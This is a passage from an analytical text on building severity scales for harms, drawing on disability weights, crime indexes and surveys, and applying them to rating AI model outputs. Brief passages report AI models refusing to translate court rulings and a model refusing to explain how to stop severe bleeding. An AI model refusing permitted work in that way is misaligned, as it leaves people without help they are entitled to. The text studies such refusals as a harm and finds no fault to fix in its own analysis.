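Each survey's correlation with the pool is inflated because the pool includes that survey's own responses. If six equally weighted surveys were uncorrelated with each other (ρ = 0), each would still correlate with the pool at 0.41. If each correlated with the pool at 0.9, the surveys would correlate with each other at only about 0.77. In the real study, more than half of the participants took the web survey, so it influenced the pool most and its correlation was inflated most. Comparing each survey with a pool of the others would have avoided this.

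One comparison in the study doesn't have this problem. The web survey, whose participants were mostly graduates, correlated directly at 0.89 with the household survey in Tanzania, where more than a third of participants had never been to school. This suggests that poor schooling alone doesn't explain the low correlation for Bangladesh. Bangladesh also had the noisiest answers, and noise lowers a correlation even when people hold the same opinions.

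The short descriptions may have affected agreement too. Salomon and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out details could make countries look more alike, by removing things people would weigh differently. It could also make them look less alike, if people filled the gaps from local experience. For example, a Tanzanian and an American reading about the same injury may imagine very different hospitals.

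The correlations also don't test the anchor, because only the web survey compared conditions with death. Everyone in Tanzania could have thought each condition ten times as bad relative to death as the web participants did and still given the same answers about who is healthier.

Salomon and colleagues also calculated Lin's concordance, a statistic that falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread, and got almost the same results as with the correlation. But they plotted normalised scores, and normalising removes most differences in level and spread. If they used the same scores for Lin's concordance, it was bound to be close to the correlation. Nord concluded that the study had clearly overstated international agreement. That seems right for the weights, but the evidence for a broadly shared order is considerably better than Nord's conclusion suggests.

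An older study found more disagreement, even about rank order. Üstün and colleagues had 241 people in 14 countries rank 17 health conditions, and the rankings of 13 of them differed significantly between countries. King and Bertino note that the differences were largest for HIV and AIDS, which carried the most stigma. The informants included health professionals, policy-makers, disabled people and carers, but there were only about 17 per country on average. Salomon and colleagues suspected that such small, selected groups had exaggerated the differences.

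### Same order, different weights

The European Disability Weights Project shows that agreement can depend on the question raters are asked. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* (Schwarzinger, Stouthard and colleagues, 2003) reports results from 232 people in England, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. About half were health professionals, and the others had an academic background. They rated conditions on a visual scale and answered time trade-off and person trade-off questions. With every method, raters in the different countries ranked the conditions in almost the same order, with average rank correlations from 0.93 to 0.96.

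The weights were another matter. The mean weights for severe angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, were:

| Method | England | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Person trade-off | 0.286 | 0.027 |
| Time trade-off | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Participants' answers to the person trade-off made angina ten times as severe in England as in Spain, but their answers to the time trade-off made it slightly more severe in Spain. Nearly the same people answered both, so the tenfold gap can't mainly be due to how bad they thought angina was. It probably reflects different views about helping many mildly ill people instead of a few very ill ones, or different ways of handling large numbers.

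Opinions about death varied as well. Schwarzinger and colleagues asked people to compare preventing quadriplegia with preventing a rapidly fatal disease. Quadriplegia received equal or higher priority from 64 percent of respondents in the Netherlands and 23 percent in Sweden. All the weights on a scale anchored with Dutch answers would therefore be higher than those on one anchored with Swedish answers, even if the two countries agreed about everything else.

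The researchers measured agreement for each method with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the weights that remains after removing differences between countries and unexplained disagreement. It was 0.72 for the visual scale and the time trade-off and 0.56 for the person trade-off, which they considered insufficient. The statistic is hard to interpret because one kind of disagreement raises it. If some people give every condition a high weight and others give every condition a low one, the correlation rises as if they agreed more.

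People within a country differed more than countries did, even in a sample of educated Europeans who had discussed their answers and could revise them. With the person trade-off, differences between countries made up 10.8 percent of the variation, and general differences between individuals made up 16.4 percent. With the time trade-off, the figures were 3 and 9.8 percent. Schwarzinger and colleagues warned that doctors and academics may share an international culture that hides national differences. That explanation fits the results from Zimbabwe.

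### Cape Town, South Korea and the Netherlands

Neethling and colleagues later repeated the paired comparisons with 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, using the burden study's software and descriptions. The weights for 51 conditions correlated with the 2010 weights at only 0.44. (The abstract labels this number R², which would make the correlation 0.66, but the text and the chart give it as the correlation.) In Lavender Hill, an untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488 and ear pain had 0.486. The figures that Neethling and colleagues used for comparison were 0.043 and 0.013.

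Neethling and colleagues suggested that people in a poor community value physical mobility more than mental ability. Severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight, and untreated injuries were near the top, which makes sense where people depend on manual work. But other results are hard to explain by what participants value. They rated moderate loss of sight as worse than blindness, and mild dementia as worse than moderate dementia. The interviews were in English, though some participants spoke Afrikaans at home. The time trade-offs also went in the opposite direction to the paired comparisons, so the researchers had to discard the trade-offs and use the 2010 weights as an anchor.

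Different values and confusion about the task both lower a correlation. A South African ministry should use the weights from Lavender Hill if people there value mobility more, but not if many of them misunderstood the task. Neethling and colleagues recognised that repeating a few pairs would have helped to separate these explanations, because people with unusual values still answer consistently.

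For *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,728 people in person and 3,188 online. They produced two sets of weights from the same paired comparisons. They anchored one by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, and the other by using the burden study's population health equivalence questions.

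| Condition | 2010 burden study | Korea, compared with full health and death | Korea, equivalence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild acute infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 |
| Ear pain | 0.018 | 0.241 | 0.273 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.281 | 0.614 | 0.348 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.376 |
| Correlation with the 2010 weights | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both Korean sets correlate with the 2010 weights at 0.80, but their weights for a mild infection are 22 and 46 times the 2010 weight. In the set based on equivalence questions, every condition had a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a year of mild infection counted for more than half as much as a year of terminal illness. That would be unacceptable as a guide to spending. Ock and colleagues preferred the other set because it spread the conditions more evenly, but an even spread doesn't show that the distances between conditions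 are right.

The recent Dutch study, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, shows a milder version of the problem. Its 3,994 participants agreed closely across ages, sexes, levels of education and states of health, with all correlations above 0.95. For the 140 conditions that both studies covered, the Dutch weights correlated at 0.94 with those from the earlier European surveys, but 76 of the Dutch weights (54 percent) lay outside the European uncertainty intervals.

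The Dutch researchers took this as a sign that Dutch preferences differ from those of other Europeans. They added that the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed people's views in the ten years between the surveys. Differences in method seem at least as likely an explanation, since the two studies worded some descriptions differently and took their anchors from different versions of the global weights. The European intervals also left out the uncertainty in the anchor, which made it easier for a Dutch weight to fall outside them.

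### Who disagrees about harmful AI requests

For AI, the most detailed evidence on individual raters comes from the PluriHarms dataset, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 raters online and gave them all the same 150 requests. They fixed the ends of the 0-to-100 scale with examples, using a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with trafficking children for 100.

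They deliberately chose requests that people would disagree about. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and a program then picked 150, mostly from the middle of the range. The average human rating rose with the intended level of harm (rank correlation 0.59). Raters disagreed most about requests of middling to fairly high harm. One example was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Either a nurse or someone in danger could ask it.

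Li and colleagues then tested what predicted the ratings. Features of the requests, such as the type of harm, explained 27 percent of the variation. Requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime scored higher, while psychological and social harms scored lower. Raters' characteristics explained only 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of characteristics. Raters who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

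Some differences appeared only for particular harms. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each had a small effect on how strongly people reacted to harm to children. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement reflects different values that developers should model. They also found that AI systems predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters.

That conclusion is partly right, because the effects are systematic and so the disagreement can't all be noise. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that many of the same raters gave very different scores to nearly equivalent requests. An individual's rating probably reflects both a stable opinion and a good deal of chance, and only repeated ratings could separate the two.

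Age, sex, politics and similar traits explain so little that a sample matching the population on all of them will still contain people who disagree widely. Matching is still worthwhile, because a panel of only graduates would probably give lower scores. But a developer can't represent public opinion by recruiting one person of each type. The dataset overrepresents borderline requests, so it can't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones. People might also agree more about outputs than about requests, because an output shows whether the model gave dangerous help.

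The average rating can be precise even when raters disagree widely. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean of 100 raters has a standard error of only 2.5. The builder should therefore look at the distribution of ratings for each output and report any split in opinion alongside the score. An average over several countries can also hide large differences in rank between them, as it did for online content in the Facebook survey in eight countries.

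### Models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers have language models judge outputs instead. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, graduate students working in 17 pairs ranked three small models' answers to each of 984 prompts by harmfulness. Three large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) ranked the same answers using the same criteria.

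The researchers measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings from the top down and equals 1 when they are identical. The large models scored between 0.70 and 0.79 with each other, but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also ranked the answers to 85 prompts. Their rankings had an overlap of 0.66 with the students' and 0.44 to 0.57 with the models'.

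The models also found fewer answers harmful than the students did. When a prompt asked how to rob someone, Llama gave the worst rating to an answer that described only the setting for a robbery, although the other answers explained how to approach the victim. Current models are far more capable than these three and might well agree better with people in a new test. The more lasting lesson is that agreement between models can mislead. These models agreed with each other more than the students agreed with the experts, so anyone who looked only at agreement between models would have thought them the more reliable raters.

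*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse to translate or summarise disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings. To select the passages, the team had three different language models compare the severity of 648 extracts in pairs, then turned the choices into a Bradley-Terry scale. They kept the 100 most severe extracts, of which 89 percent concerned sexual offences or minors and the rest physical violence.

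The three models' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.73, so two models put roughly 86 percent of all pairs in the same order. Wuhrmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the order was reliable and not a quirk of any single model. That is probably good enough for choosing test passages, but it would not be enough for a scale of damage, because the models could share a bias. All three might rank sexual offences above equally damaging assaults because they had learned to treat sexual content as especially sensitive. They would still agree just as closely, but the scale would overstate the damage done by sexual offences relative to assaults.

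Agreement among models does not show that their ratings are accurate. Developers train them on much of the same text and adjust them with similar methods and similar rules about harmful content, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose each of three models correctly picks the worse of two harms 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

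People, like models, can share mistakes, so agreement between countries doesn't prove that a disability weight is correct. But under the democratic argument for public ratings, people's opinions have some authority of their own. Because models' opinions have no such authority, anyone who builds a severity scale from models' ratings has to show that those ratings match something else.

The builder can start by testing a model on the pairs of outputs used to test the definition of severity. A model that gets these wrong is unsuitable as a rater, though passing shows only that it can apply the definition to easy cases.

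For harder cases, the builder needs human judgements. A sensible plan is to have people compare a random sample of pairs from every category of harm, and to keep their answers out of the model's instructions. The builder can then check the model's accuracy in each category, since overall accuracy could be 85 percent even if the model does poorly in one of them. If the model matches the human majority on 90 percent of fraud cases but 60 percent of self-harm cases, it can rate the fraud cases, but people should rate the self-harm cases.

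A comparison of model and human ratings should include how often people agree with each other. If two randomly chosen people agree on 75 percent of difficult pairs, a model that agrees with a random person on 75 percent of them does as well as another person. The model's errors may still lean consistently in one direction, while different people's errors cancel out, so the builder should also compare the average model and human scores for each type of harm. The builder should take particular care when a model rates outputs from the same company's models, since a shared blind spot could make a harmful output look harmless to the rater.

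### Testing agreement before publishing a score

The tests in health and crime suggest a better procedure than reporting one high correlation. The builder should recruit at least two groups that might disagree, such as people in two countries where the model is widely used, and give them identical descriptions. Both groups should answer the anchoring questions as well as the comparisons. The builder can then calculate each group's scores using only that group's anchor, and compare the scores themselves.

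Suppose two groups rank 60 outputs almost identically, but the first considers 50 serious frauds as bad as one death and the second considers 500 as bad. If an update to a model prevents one death and causes 100 frauds, it makes things worse by the first group's scores and better by the second's. The builder should report both results, because averaging the two ratios would give a clear answer that depends on how many people happened to come from each group.

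Where the groups differ most, interviewing a few raters can be more useful than collecting another thousand ratings. If raters in one country score a leaked home address much higher than raters elsewhere do, they may have imagined violence that the others did not consider. The builder can write two descriptions, one with violence and one without, and ask both groups to rate each one. If the gap disappears, the groups had pictured different outcomes. If it remains, they probably value privacy differently, and the published score should include the range of ratings.

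## Taking weights from criminal sentences instead of surveys

Someone building a severity score can use judgements that legislators and courts have already made instead of recruiting raters. Courts punish murder more heavily than shoplifting, so sentence length could serve as the score. Statisticians and police in several countries now weight crimes this way. Survey scores have had less practical use. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud write in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* that no police force ever adopted the scores from Sellin and Wolfgang's line of research for operational use.

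### Three indexes and their formulas

In 2004, Canadian police chiefs asked the national statistics agency for a better measure than the crime rate, about 40 percent of which came from minor thefts and mischief. Statistics Canada's *The Crime Severity Index* describes the result. The weight of each offence is:

weight = share of convicted offenders sent to prison × average prison sentence in days

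If a fifth of convicted thieves went to prison for an average of 145 days, theft would have a weight of 0.2 × 145, or 29. Moreau's *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index* lists 29 as the current weight for property theft and over 8,200 for murder. To calculate the index, Statistics Canada multiplies the number of recorded offences of each type by its weight, adds up the results, divides by the population and scales the total so that 2006 equals 100. The index fell 5 percent in 2025, to 75.01, according to Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026).

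The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Sherman and colleagues published in 2016 for England and Wales, uses official sentencing guidelines instead of actual sentences:

weight = days in prison at the guideline's lowest starting point for a first offender

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index gives murder a weight of 5,475 days because the starting point for sentencing is 15 years. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the number of days someone on the minimum wage would need to work to pay it. The index leaves out crimes that police or store detectives discover themselves, because more searches would produce more recorded drug offences even if drug use stayed the same. Cambridge EBP's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* gives February 2026 as the latest update and reports that London's Metropolitan Police uses the index to identify the most dangerous suspects in violence against women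 and girls.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) went back to actual sentences for its Crime Severity Score, but included milder punishments:

weight = (share imprisoned × average days) + (share given community orders × equivalent days) + (share fined × equivalent days)

ONS (2016) calculates a weight for shoplifting, for which courts sentenced 358,955 people from 2011 to 2015. Nineteen percent went to prison for an average of 56 days. ONS counted the community orders given to 24 percent as 8 days each, and the fines paid by 17 percent, which averaged £85, as about one day. Averaged over everyone sentenced, these add up to 10.6 + 1.9 + 0.2 days, a weight of about 13. The other 140,000 or so people received suspended sentences, discharges and other outcomes that count as zero, although a suspended prison sentence is surely harsher than an £85 fine. ONS updated the weights in 2021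 using sentences up to March 2019. The latest edition, ONS's *Crime Severity Score* (2025), covers the year to March 2025.

### When the count falls and the score rises

Suppose a town has fewer shopliftings one year but more robberies. *Mixed signals for police improvement* (Higgins, 2017) quotes the original ONS weights for these crimes, which are 13 for shoplifting and 746 for robbery.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
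|---|---|---|
| Shopliftings | 1,000 | 800 |
| Robberies | 10 | 20 |
| Number of crimes | 1,010 | 820 |
| Weighted total | 20,460 | 25,320 |

The number of crimes falls by 19 percent and the weighted total rises by 24 percent. Similarly, between 2003 and 2016, recorded crime in the English county of Suffolk fell from 73 to 61 offences per 1,000 people, a drop of 17 percent, while the severity score rose by 12 percent.

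ONS warns that better crime recording was probably an important reason for Suffolk's increase, so the increase doesn't show that Suffolk became more dangerous. Inspectors found in 2014 that police in England and Wales had failed to record about 19 percent of the crimes they should have. Forces then improved their records, especially for violent and sexual offences. Because these offences have high weights, a weighted score can be more sensitive to changes in recording than a plain count.

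Higgins argues that a rising score may be good news if more victims of sexual abuse are coming forward. He also warns that judging police by the score could tempt them to under-record rapes and serious assaults, the crimes that matter most. AI developers would face both problems. A company that makes it easier for users to report serious harm will get a worse score, and a team whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to classify a serious incident as a minor one. To compare two models, evaluators should run the same test prompts on both and have someone outside the team classify the failures.

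Weighting crimes often makes little difference over large areas. ONS found similar national trends in its weighted score and the plain crime rate. In Canada, a study by Boivin found a correlation of 0.926 between the weighted and unweighted measures, as cited in *The adoption of a crime harm index* (van Ruitenburg and Ruiter, 2022).

### The case for using sentences

Statistics Canada wanted weights that were objective, easy to understand and based on data it already had. It considered public opinion, the financial cost of crime and maximum legal penalties, and found that none met all its criteria. ONS also rejected survey data and costs, as too complex or not detailed enough.

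Sherman and colleagues set three tests for an index: it should come out of a democratic process, give consistent results and cost almost nothing. Their own index needs only two extra columns in a spreadsheet. They consider the democratic test essential because police officers in Britain, Australia and Latin America told them they could not openly use a harm index without government approval. Parliament gave the task of writing sentencing guidelines to a council of judges and other experts, who consult widely. Anyone who disagrees with a weight can therefore complain to a public body, which is harder to do when the weight is an average of students' survey answers.

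Another advantage of using actual sentences is that judges hear the evidence in a case, whereas survey ratings depend on the wording of a short description.

### Blame, criminal records and politics

Sherman and colleagues say that they want to measure harm "independent of culpability", and that a murder does the same harm whether or not the killer has a criminal record. Using the starting point for a first offender does remove the effect of the record. But it leaves in the effect of intent, as some of the weights listed by Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, make clear:

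| Offence | Cambridge weight | ONS weight |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 | 7,979 |
| Attempted murder | 3,285 | 4,663 |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | 1,095 | 1,092 |
| Threat to kill | 10 | 280 |
| Causing death by careless driving | 3 | 112 |

Three of these offences leave someone dead, yet the Cambridge weight for homicide is 1,825 times the weight for a death caused by careless driving. Both indexes also rate a threat to kill as worse than a death caused by careless driving. These weights are defensible as a guide to punishment, since a careless driver doesn't intend harm, but they are plainly wrong as a measure of damage.

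Actual sentences reflect still more factors unrelated to harm. Offenders in England and Wales who plead guilty early get a third off their sentence. Shoplifters are often repeat offenders, which lengthens their sentences. Police also deal with many minor shoplifting cases through fixed penalties, so the cases that reach court are worse than average. Judges may also send fewer people to prison because prisons are full, as the most senior judge in England and Wales recommended in 2016.

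Because of these differences, robbery has 18 times the weight of burglary in the Cambridge index but only 1.7 times in the ONS score. Ashby calculated that burglary of homes made up 2.1 percent of all crime harm in England and Wales by the Cambridge weights and 16.1 percent by the ONS weights. The West Midlands had the third-highest harm per resident of any police area on the Cambridge index and the 17th-highest on the ONS score. If the government distributed a quarter of its police grants according to harm, the choice of index would change the annual grant by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces. Ashby saw no reason to prefer either index, but wanted researchers to settle on one so that they could compare results.

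Another objection is that the reasoning is circular. Van Ruitenburg and Ruiter cite Paoli and Greenfield, who argue that sentences already reflect earlier decisions about which crimes deserve attention, so they aren't independent evidence for setting priorities. If a newspaper campaign led courts to lengthen burglary sentences by half, the ONS weight for burglary of a home would eventually rise from 438 to 657, and burglary would look more urgent even though victims were no worse off. ONS plans to apply updated weights to past years too. This prevents a sudden jump in the trend, but it also means that new weights in 2026 can change the official severity of crime in 2005.

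### Scales derived from sentencing data

To combine prison with milder punishments, ONS had to decide how many days in prison a fine is worth. It divided the average fine by £88, an estimate of a day's earnings. By this rule, paying £88 is as bad as a day in prison, but many people would pay far more to stay out. The Cambridge index has a similar problem. Its researchers noticed that the minimum wage had risen faster than the income figure behind the fines, but kept the weights for the three lowest bands of fines at 1, 2 and 3. These weights are a sensible convention rather than a measurement, chosen partly to keep the fines clearly below community orders.

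In *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, Pina-Sánchez and Gosling examine how to rate the severity of different sentences, rather than crimes, on one scale. They criticise methods that infer how harsh a punishment is from how often courts use it for each type of crime. These methods assume that courts always punish in exact proportion to the seriousness of the crime, and the scores can be "nonsensical" if courts don't. For example, suppose courts gave short suspended sentences mostly to violent offenders with strong excuses, and long ones mostly to fraudsters. These methods could then rate the shorter sentence as harsher.

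Pina-Sánchez and Gosling prefer paired comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two sentences is harsher than to say by how much. They consider magnitude estimates unreliable, since the answers vary so widely that the scale depends on who takes part. They also dropped Thurstone's assumption that judgements of every item vary equally. At a four-hour workshop, six criminal law experts all agreed that some punishments vary more in severity than others. Suspended sentences, for instance, can come with many different conditions, so their severity varies much more than that of fines.

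Their criticism also applies to the crime indexes, which make the same assumption in the other direction by inferring the seriousness of a crime from its punishment. A better scale of punishments would fix the conversion of fines into days, but the weights would still reflect blame. Someone who wants to measure damage can have raters compare the harms directly instead of using punishments.

### How far sentences and surveys agree

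Van Ruitenburg and Ruiter reviewed 141 documents on sentence-based indexes and listed comparison with public opinion among the tasks for future research. A rough comparison is possible using the 1977 American survey:

| | 1977 survey | Cambridge index | ONS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 35.6 | 5,475 | 7,979 |
| Rape | 25.8 | 1,825 | 2,895 |
| Picking a pocket | 3.3 | 20 | 86 |
| Pickpocketings equal to one killing | 11 | 274 | 93 |

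All three put the crimes in the same order, as expected with crimes this different. The ratios differ widely, even between the two sentence-based indexes. The survey's pickpocket took only $10, so its ratio for a typical pickpocketing today would probably be lower than 11. The countries, dates and definitions also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from using sentences instead of a survey.

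The ratios from sentences look more reasonable than the survey's, but hardly anyone would accept a killing to prevent 274 pickpocketings either. Prison terms can't go far beyond a human lifetime, which limits the scores of the worst crimes. Statistics Canada counts a life sentence as 25 years, and the ONS counts a life sentence for murder as 30 years.

### Penalties, damages and platform sanctions for AI harms

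A developer could match each harmful outcome of a model's output to the nearest crime and use that crime's weight. This would give a quick first ranking of outcomes that someone causes deliberately, such as a fraud or a stabbing, but it works badly for accidents. If a user dies because a model wrongly listed two medicines as safe together, the nearest crime might be homicide, which has a Cambridge weight of 5,475, or causing death by careless driving, which has a weight of 3.

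Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales offer a partial solution, because many grade harm and culpability separately. The developer could compare the starting points for different levels of harm while keeping culpability the same. The resulting ratios would still be ratios of prison terms, so the developer would need to check them against another method, such as a person trade-off.

Civil damages are closer to a measure of harm than criminal sentences are, since their main purpose is to make up for a loss. But a court may award a surgeon more than a cleaner for the same hand injury, because the surgeon loses more income. A death can also lead to a smaller award than an injury that requires decades of care. Many cases end in private settlements, so published awards may not be typical.

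Platforms punish users with warnings, suspensions and bans. These sanctions cover content that no court has dealt with, but they have even fewer levels than the Pennsylvania scale that Sherman and colleagues criticised for running only from 1 to 14. Someone who posts pirated films and someone who plans a massacre may both get a permanent ban. The company also writes its own rules, so a developer that took weights from its own sanctions could improve its score by relaxing them.

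### Harms with no penalty, or a different one in each country

Many harms from model outputs have no obvious criminal penalty. A chatbot may encourage a lonely adult to drop their friends, a coding agent may delete someone's family photos by mistake, or a model may refuse to explain how to stop severe bleeding. Someone building a severity scale from criminal law would have to score these harms at zero or borrow a weight from something else.

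The crime indexes also borrow weights for offences that lack their own. The Cambridge index gives new offences under Britain's Online Safety Act the weight of a "near" offence until sentencing guidelines exist. ONS had no recent sentences for treason, so it used the weight for violent disorder. That hardly affects a crime total, because treason is so rare. But courts have the fewest cases for the gravest possible AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic, and a borrowed weight could badly understate their severity.

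Other outputs are legal in one country and criminal in another. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, and laws on helping someone get an abortion vary widely. The law can also change while the harm stays the same. In an example Statistics Canada gave for its index in 2009, a murder weighed 1,000 times as much as possessing cannabis. Canada legalised possession of small amounts for adults in 2018.

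Developers have to follow local law, so they need to know whether an output is illegal. The builder can record legality for each country, separately from the severity score. If legality counted toward the score, the same advice with the same consequences could be rated harmless in one country and severe in another.

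## Adding scores up and comparing kinds of harm

Once harms have scores, people usually add them. A crime index adds up a year's offences, a burden study adds up DALYs, and a benchmark adds up a model's failures. These totals depend on additivity, the assumption that several harms together are as severe as the sum of their separate scores. The 1977 crime survey allows a simple test of this assumption because some of its items differ only in the number of victims.

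### One bomb and twenty deaths

The survey included five versions of a bomb exploding in a public building:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody injured | 24.5 |
| 20 people injured | 30.5 |
| One person injured | 33.0 |
| One person killed | 43.9 |
| 20 people killed | 72.1 |

A bomb that kills 20 people scores only 1.6 times as much as a bomb that kills one. Part of each score is for setting off the bomb at all, so it is fairer to subtract the 24.5 points given to a bomb that injures nobody. One death then adds 19.4 points. If each of the 20 deaths added 19.4 points, the bomb that kills 20 people would score 24.5 + 20 × 19.4 = 412.5, almost six times its actual score.

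The two injury scores may be in the wrong order because different people rated them, but that can't explain the scores for deaths. Every form in the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey included the bomb that kills 20, so everyone who rated the bomb that kills one person also saw the one that kills 20. The result also holds for pollution. A factory that knowingly pollutes a city's water scores 19.9 if one person dies and 39.1 if 20 die.

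Adding the scores for different kinds of harm works somewhat better. Rape scores 25.8 and a killing 35.6, a total of 61.4, while a rape that causes the victim's death scores 52.8. Stolen money adds less to the score when the crime is also violent. Raising the amount from $10 to $1,000 adds 5.2 points to a simple theft, but only 3.1 points to a robbery in which the victim is shot and needs hospital treatment.

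An index that adds up scores does not reflect this. Twenty separate killings add up to 20 × 35.6 = 712 points, about ten times the score of the bomb that kills 20. A city with one massacre would look far safer than a city with the same number of deaths spread over a year. An analyst could avoid this by counting the bomb as 20 killings, but would then discard the raters' score for the bomb.

Theft has the same problem. One theft of $1,000 scores 6.9, ten thefts of $100 score 36, and a hundred thefts of $10 score 170. The hundred small thefts may well be worse than the single large one, since they upset and inconvenience more people, but nobody asked the raters whether they were about 25 times as bad.

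AI developers will have to make similar decisions. If 20 people follow the same dangerous advice from a model and die, staff could record one incident or 20. With scores like those from 1977, that decision would affect the total more than most improvements to the model could. Whoever builds the scale needs to define what counts as one harm before anyone adds up the scores.

### What researchers made of additivity

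In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton asked whether one homicide equals ten petty thefts, or 100, or 1,000. He thought they had no strict common denominator. Gottfredson (1981), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, quotes Merton and contrasts him with Sellin and Wolfgang, who treated judged seriousness as the common denominator. Gottfredson points out that the major attempts to scale crimes had all assumed a single dimension without systematically testing that assumption.

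Measuring different kinds of harm in the same unit may not settle how they compare. Prison time is one such unit, but Gottfredson notes that the US Supreme Court had accepted a life sentence for three property offences with total losses under $300, while some murderers were released after fairly short terms.

Gottfredson, Young and Laufer studied additivity in 1980, looking at how the elements of an offence interact in seriousness scales. Gottfredson cites their work for the point that these elements combine in complex ways. In his next study, which had 1,024 students judge 162 offences, he therefore kept aggravating and mitigating circumstances out of the descriptions as far as possible. This made the individual acts easier to compare, but an index has to score real crimes, which have such circumstances.

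Collins (1988), in *Some Cautionary Notes on the Use of the Sellin-Wolfgang Index*, was concerned with earlier steps in the calculation. Collins compared five kinds of average for 13 offences and called for common rules on zeros and on the limits used in coding answers, so that other researchers could replicate the results. These cautions matter for addition too, because the choice of average can make additivity fail even when every rater adds perfectly:

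| | Harm A | Harm B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Rater 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The arithmetic means add up, but the geometric means of the parts sum to only 6 (3 + 3), which is less than the geometric mean of the combination. Using geometric means can make a combination score higher than the sum of its parts but never lower, so it doesn't explain the low score for 20 deaths. Still, anyone who tests additivity on geometric means should expect some failures unrelated to the raters' opinions.

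### Should the raters or the sum prevail?

One explanation for the bomb scores is that people respond too weakly to the number of people harmed. The injury scores are surely a mistake, because hardly anyone who compared the two bombs directly would say that injuring 20 people is less serious than injuring one. In the European health surveys, too, the number of patients had little effect on people's choices. On this view, raters should have added up the harm to each victim, because the twentieth victim loses as much as the first.

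But the raters were asked about seriousness, which includes wrongfulness, so they may not have been trying to measure total harm. The bomber commits one act with one intention however many people are in the building. A bomb that injures nobody scores almost as high as rape, so the raters evidently put a lot of weight on what the bomber did or risked. Someone who thinks this way can call 20 deaths much less than 20 times as serious as one without contradicting themselves.

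Both explanations probably apply, and the purpose of the score should decide which answer to use. A judge sentencing the bomber has reason to care about blame. A developer who wants to know how much damage a model did should score the harm to one person and multiply by the number of people harmed. The developer can also ask raters how many single-death attacks would be as bad as one attack that kills 20. If most say about 20, their low scores in a rating task come from the way they use numbers. If they say two, even after reading a definition based on damage, they are probably still judging something other than damage.

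Multiplying by the number of people is also wrong when the harms affect each other. A town can manage after losing one of its five doctors, but losing all five is more than five times as bad because patients have nowhere to go. The builder should write a separate description of the combined outcome and have people rate it as a whole.

### Value choices in the DALY

The DALY is designed to add up across people, so 20 deaths at the same age always count 20 times as much as one. This avoids the problem with the bombs, but the designer of such a total must decide what to include.

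Most critics have focused on a few of these decisions, especially the age weights and discounting that the burden study later dropped. In *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, Schroeder identifies at least eight value choices, counting a choice only if researchers made it for ethical or social reasons. Discounting future benefits because we owe more to people alive today meets this test, but discounting them because a cheap cure may arrive first does not, since that is a prediction.

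By this test, age weighting and discounting were both value choices. The age weight rose from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and then declined. Its designers argued that the wellbeing of some age groups helps the rest of society to flourish. They discounted future health mainly because they feared that present generations might otherwise have to make excessive sacrifices for later ones.

Another, less obvious choice is which life expectancy to use when counting the years lost to a death. If analysts used local life expectancy, the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali would count for less than the death of a woman the same age in Paris. Murray considered this unfair and gave all women of the same age the same life expectancy. The early studies gave women 2.5 more years than men at birth to reflect a biological difference. Later researchers removed the gap, partly because they saw no reason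 for society to have lower aspirations for men's health.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine illnesses in one person. The 2010 study multiplied the health that remains after each condition:

combined weight = 1 − (1 − weight of A) × (1 − weight of B)

If two conditions each have a weight of 0.2, multiplying the share of health each one leaves gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of full health, so their combined weight is 0.36. For the 1990 study, Murray instead added the weights of conditions that occurred together by chance, which gives 0.4. He argued that with multiplication, going blind would add less to the burden in a population where many people were already disabled.

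That is a reasonable concern, but addition can produce absurd results. Three conditions with weights of 0.4 add up to 1.2, which is worse than death (a weight of 1), whereas the multiplicative formula gives 0.78. Neither formula fits every case. Schroeder thinks being both blind and deaf is probably far worse than either alone would suggest, while losing a foot may add little for someone who already uses a wheelchair.

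Researchers also have to choose whether a burden study counts the disability that people experience this year or all the future disability that this year's illnesses will cause. The 1990 study counted future disability because doing so highlighted current trends in disease. The 2010 study switched to current disability because that was more useful for planning services.

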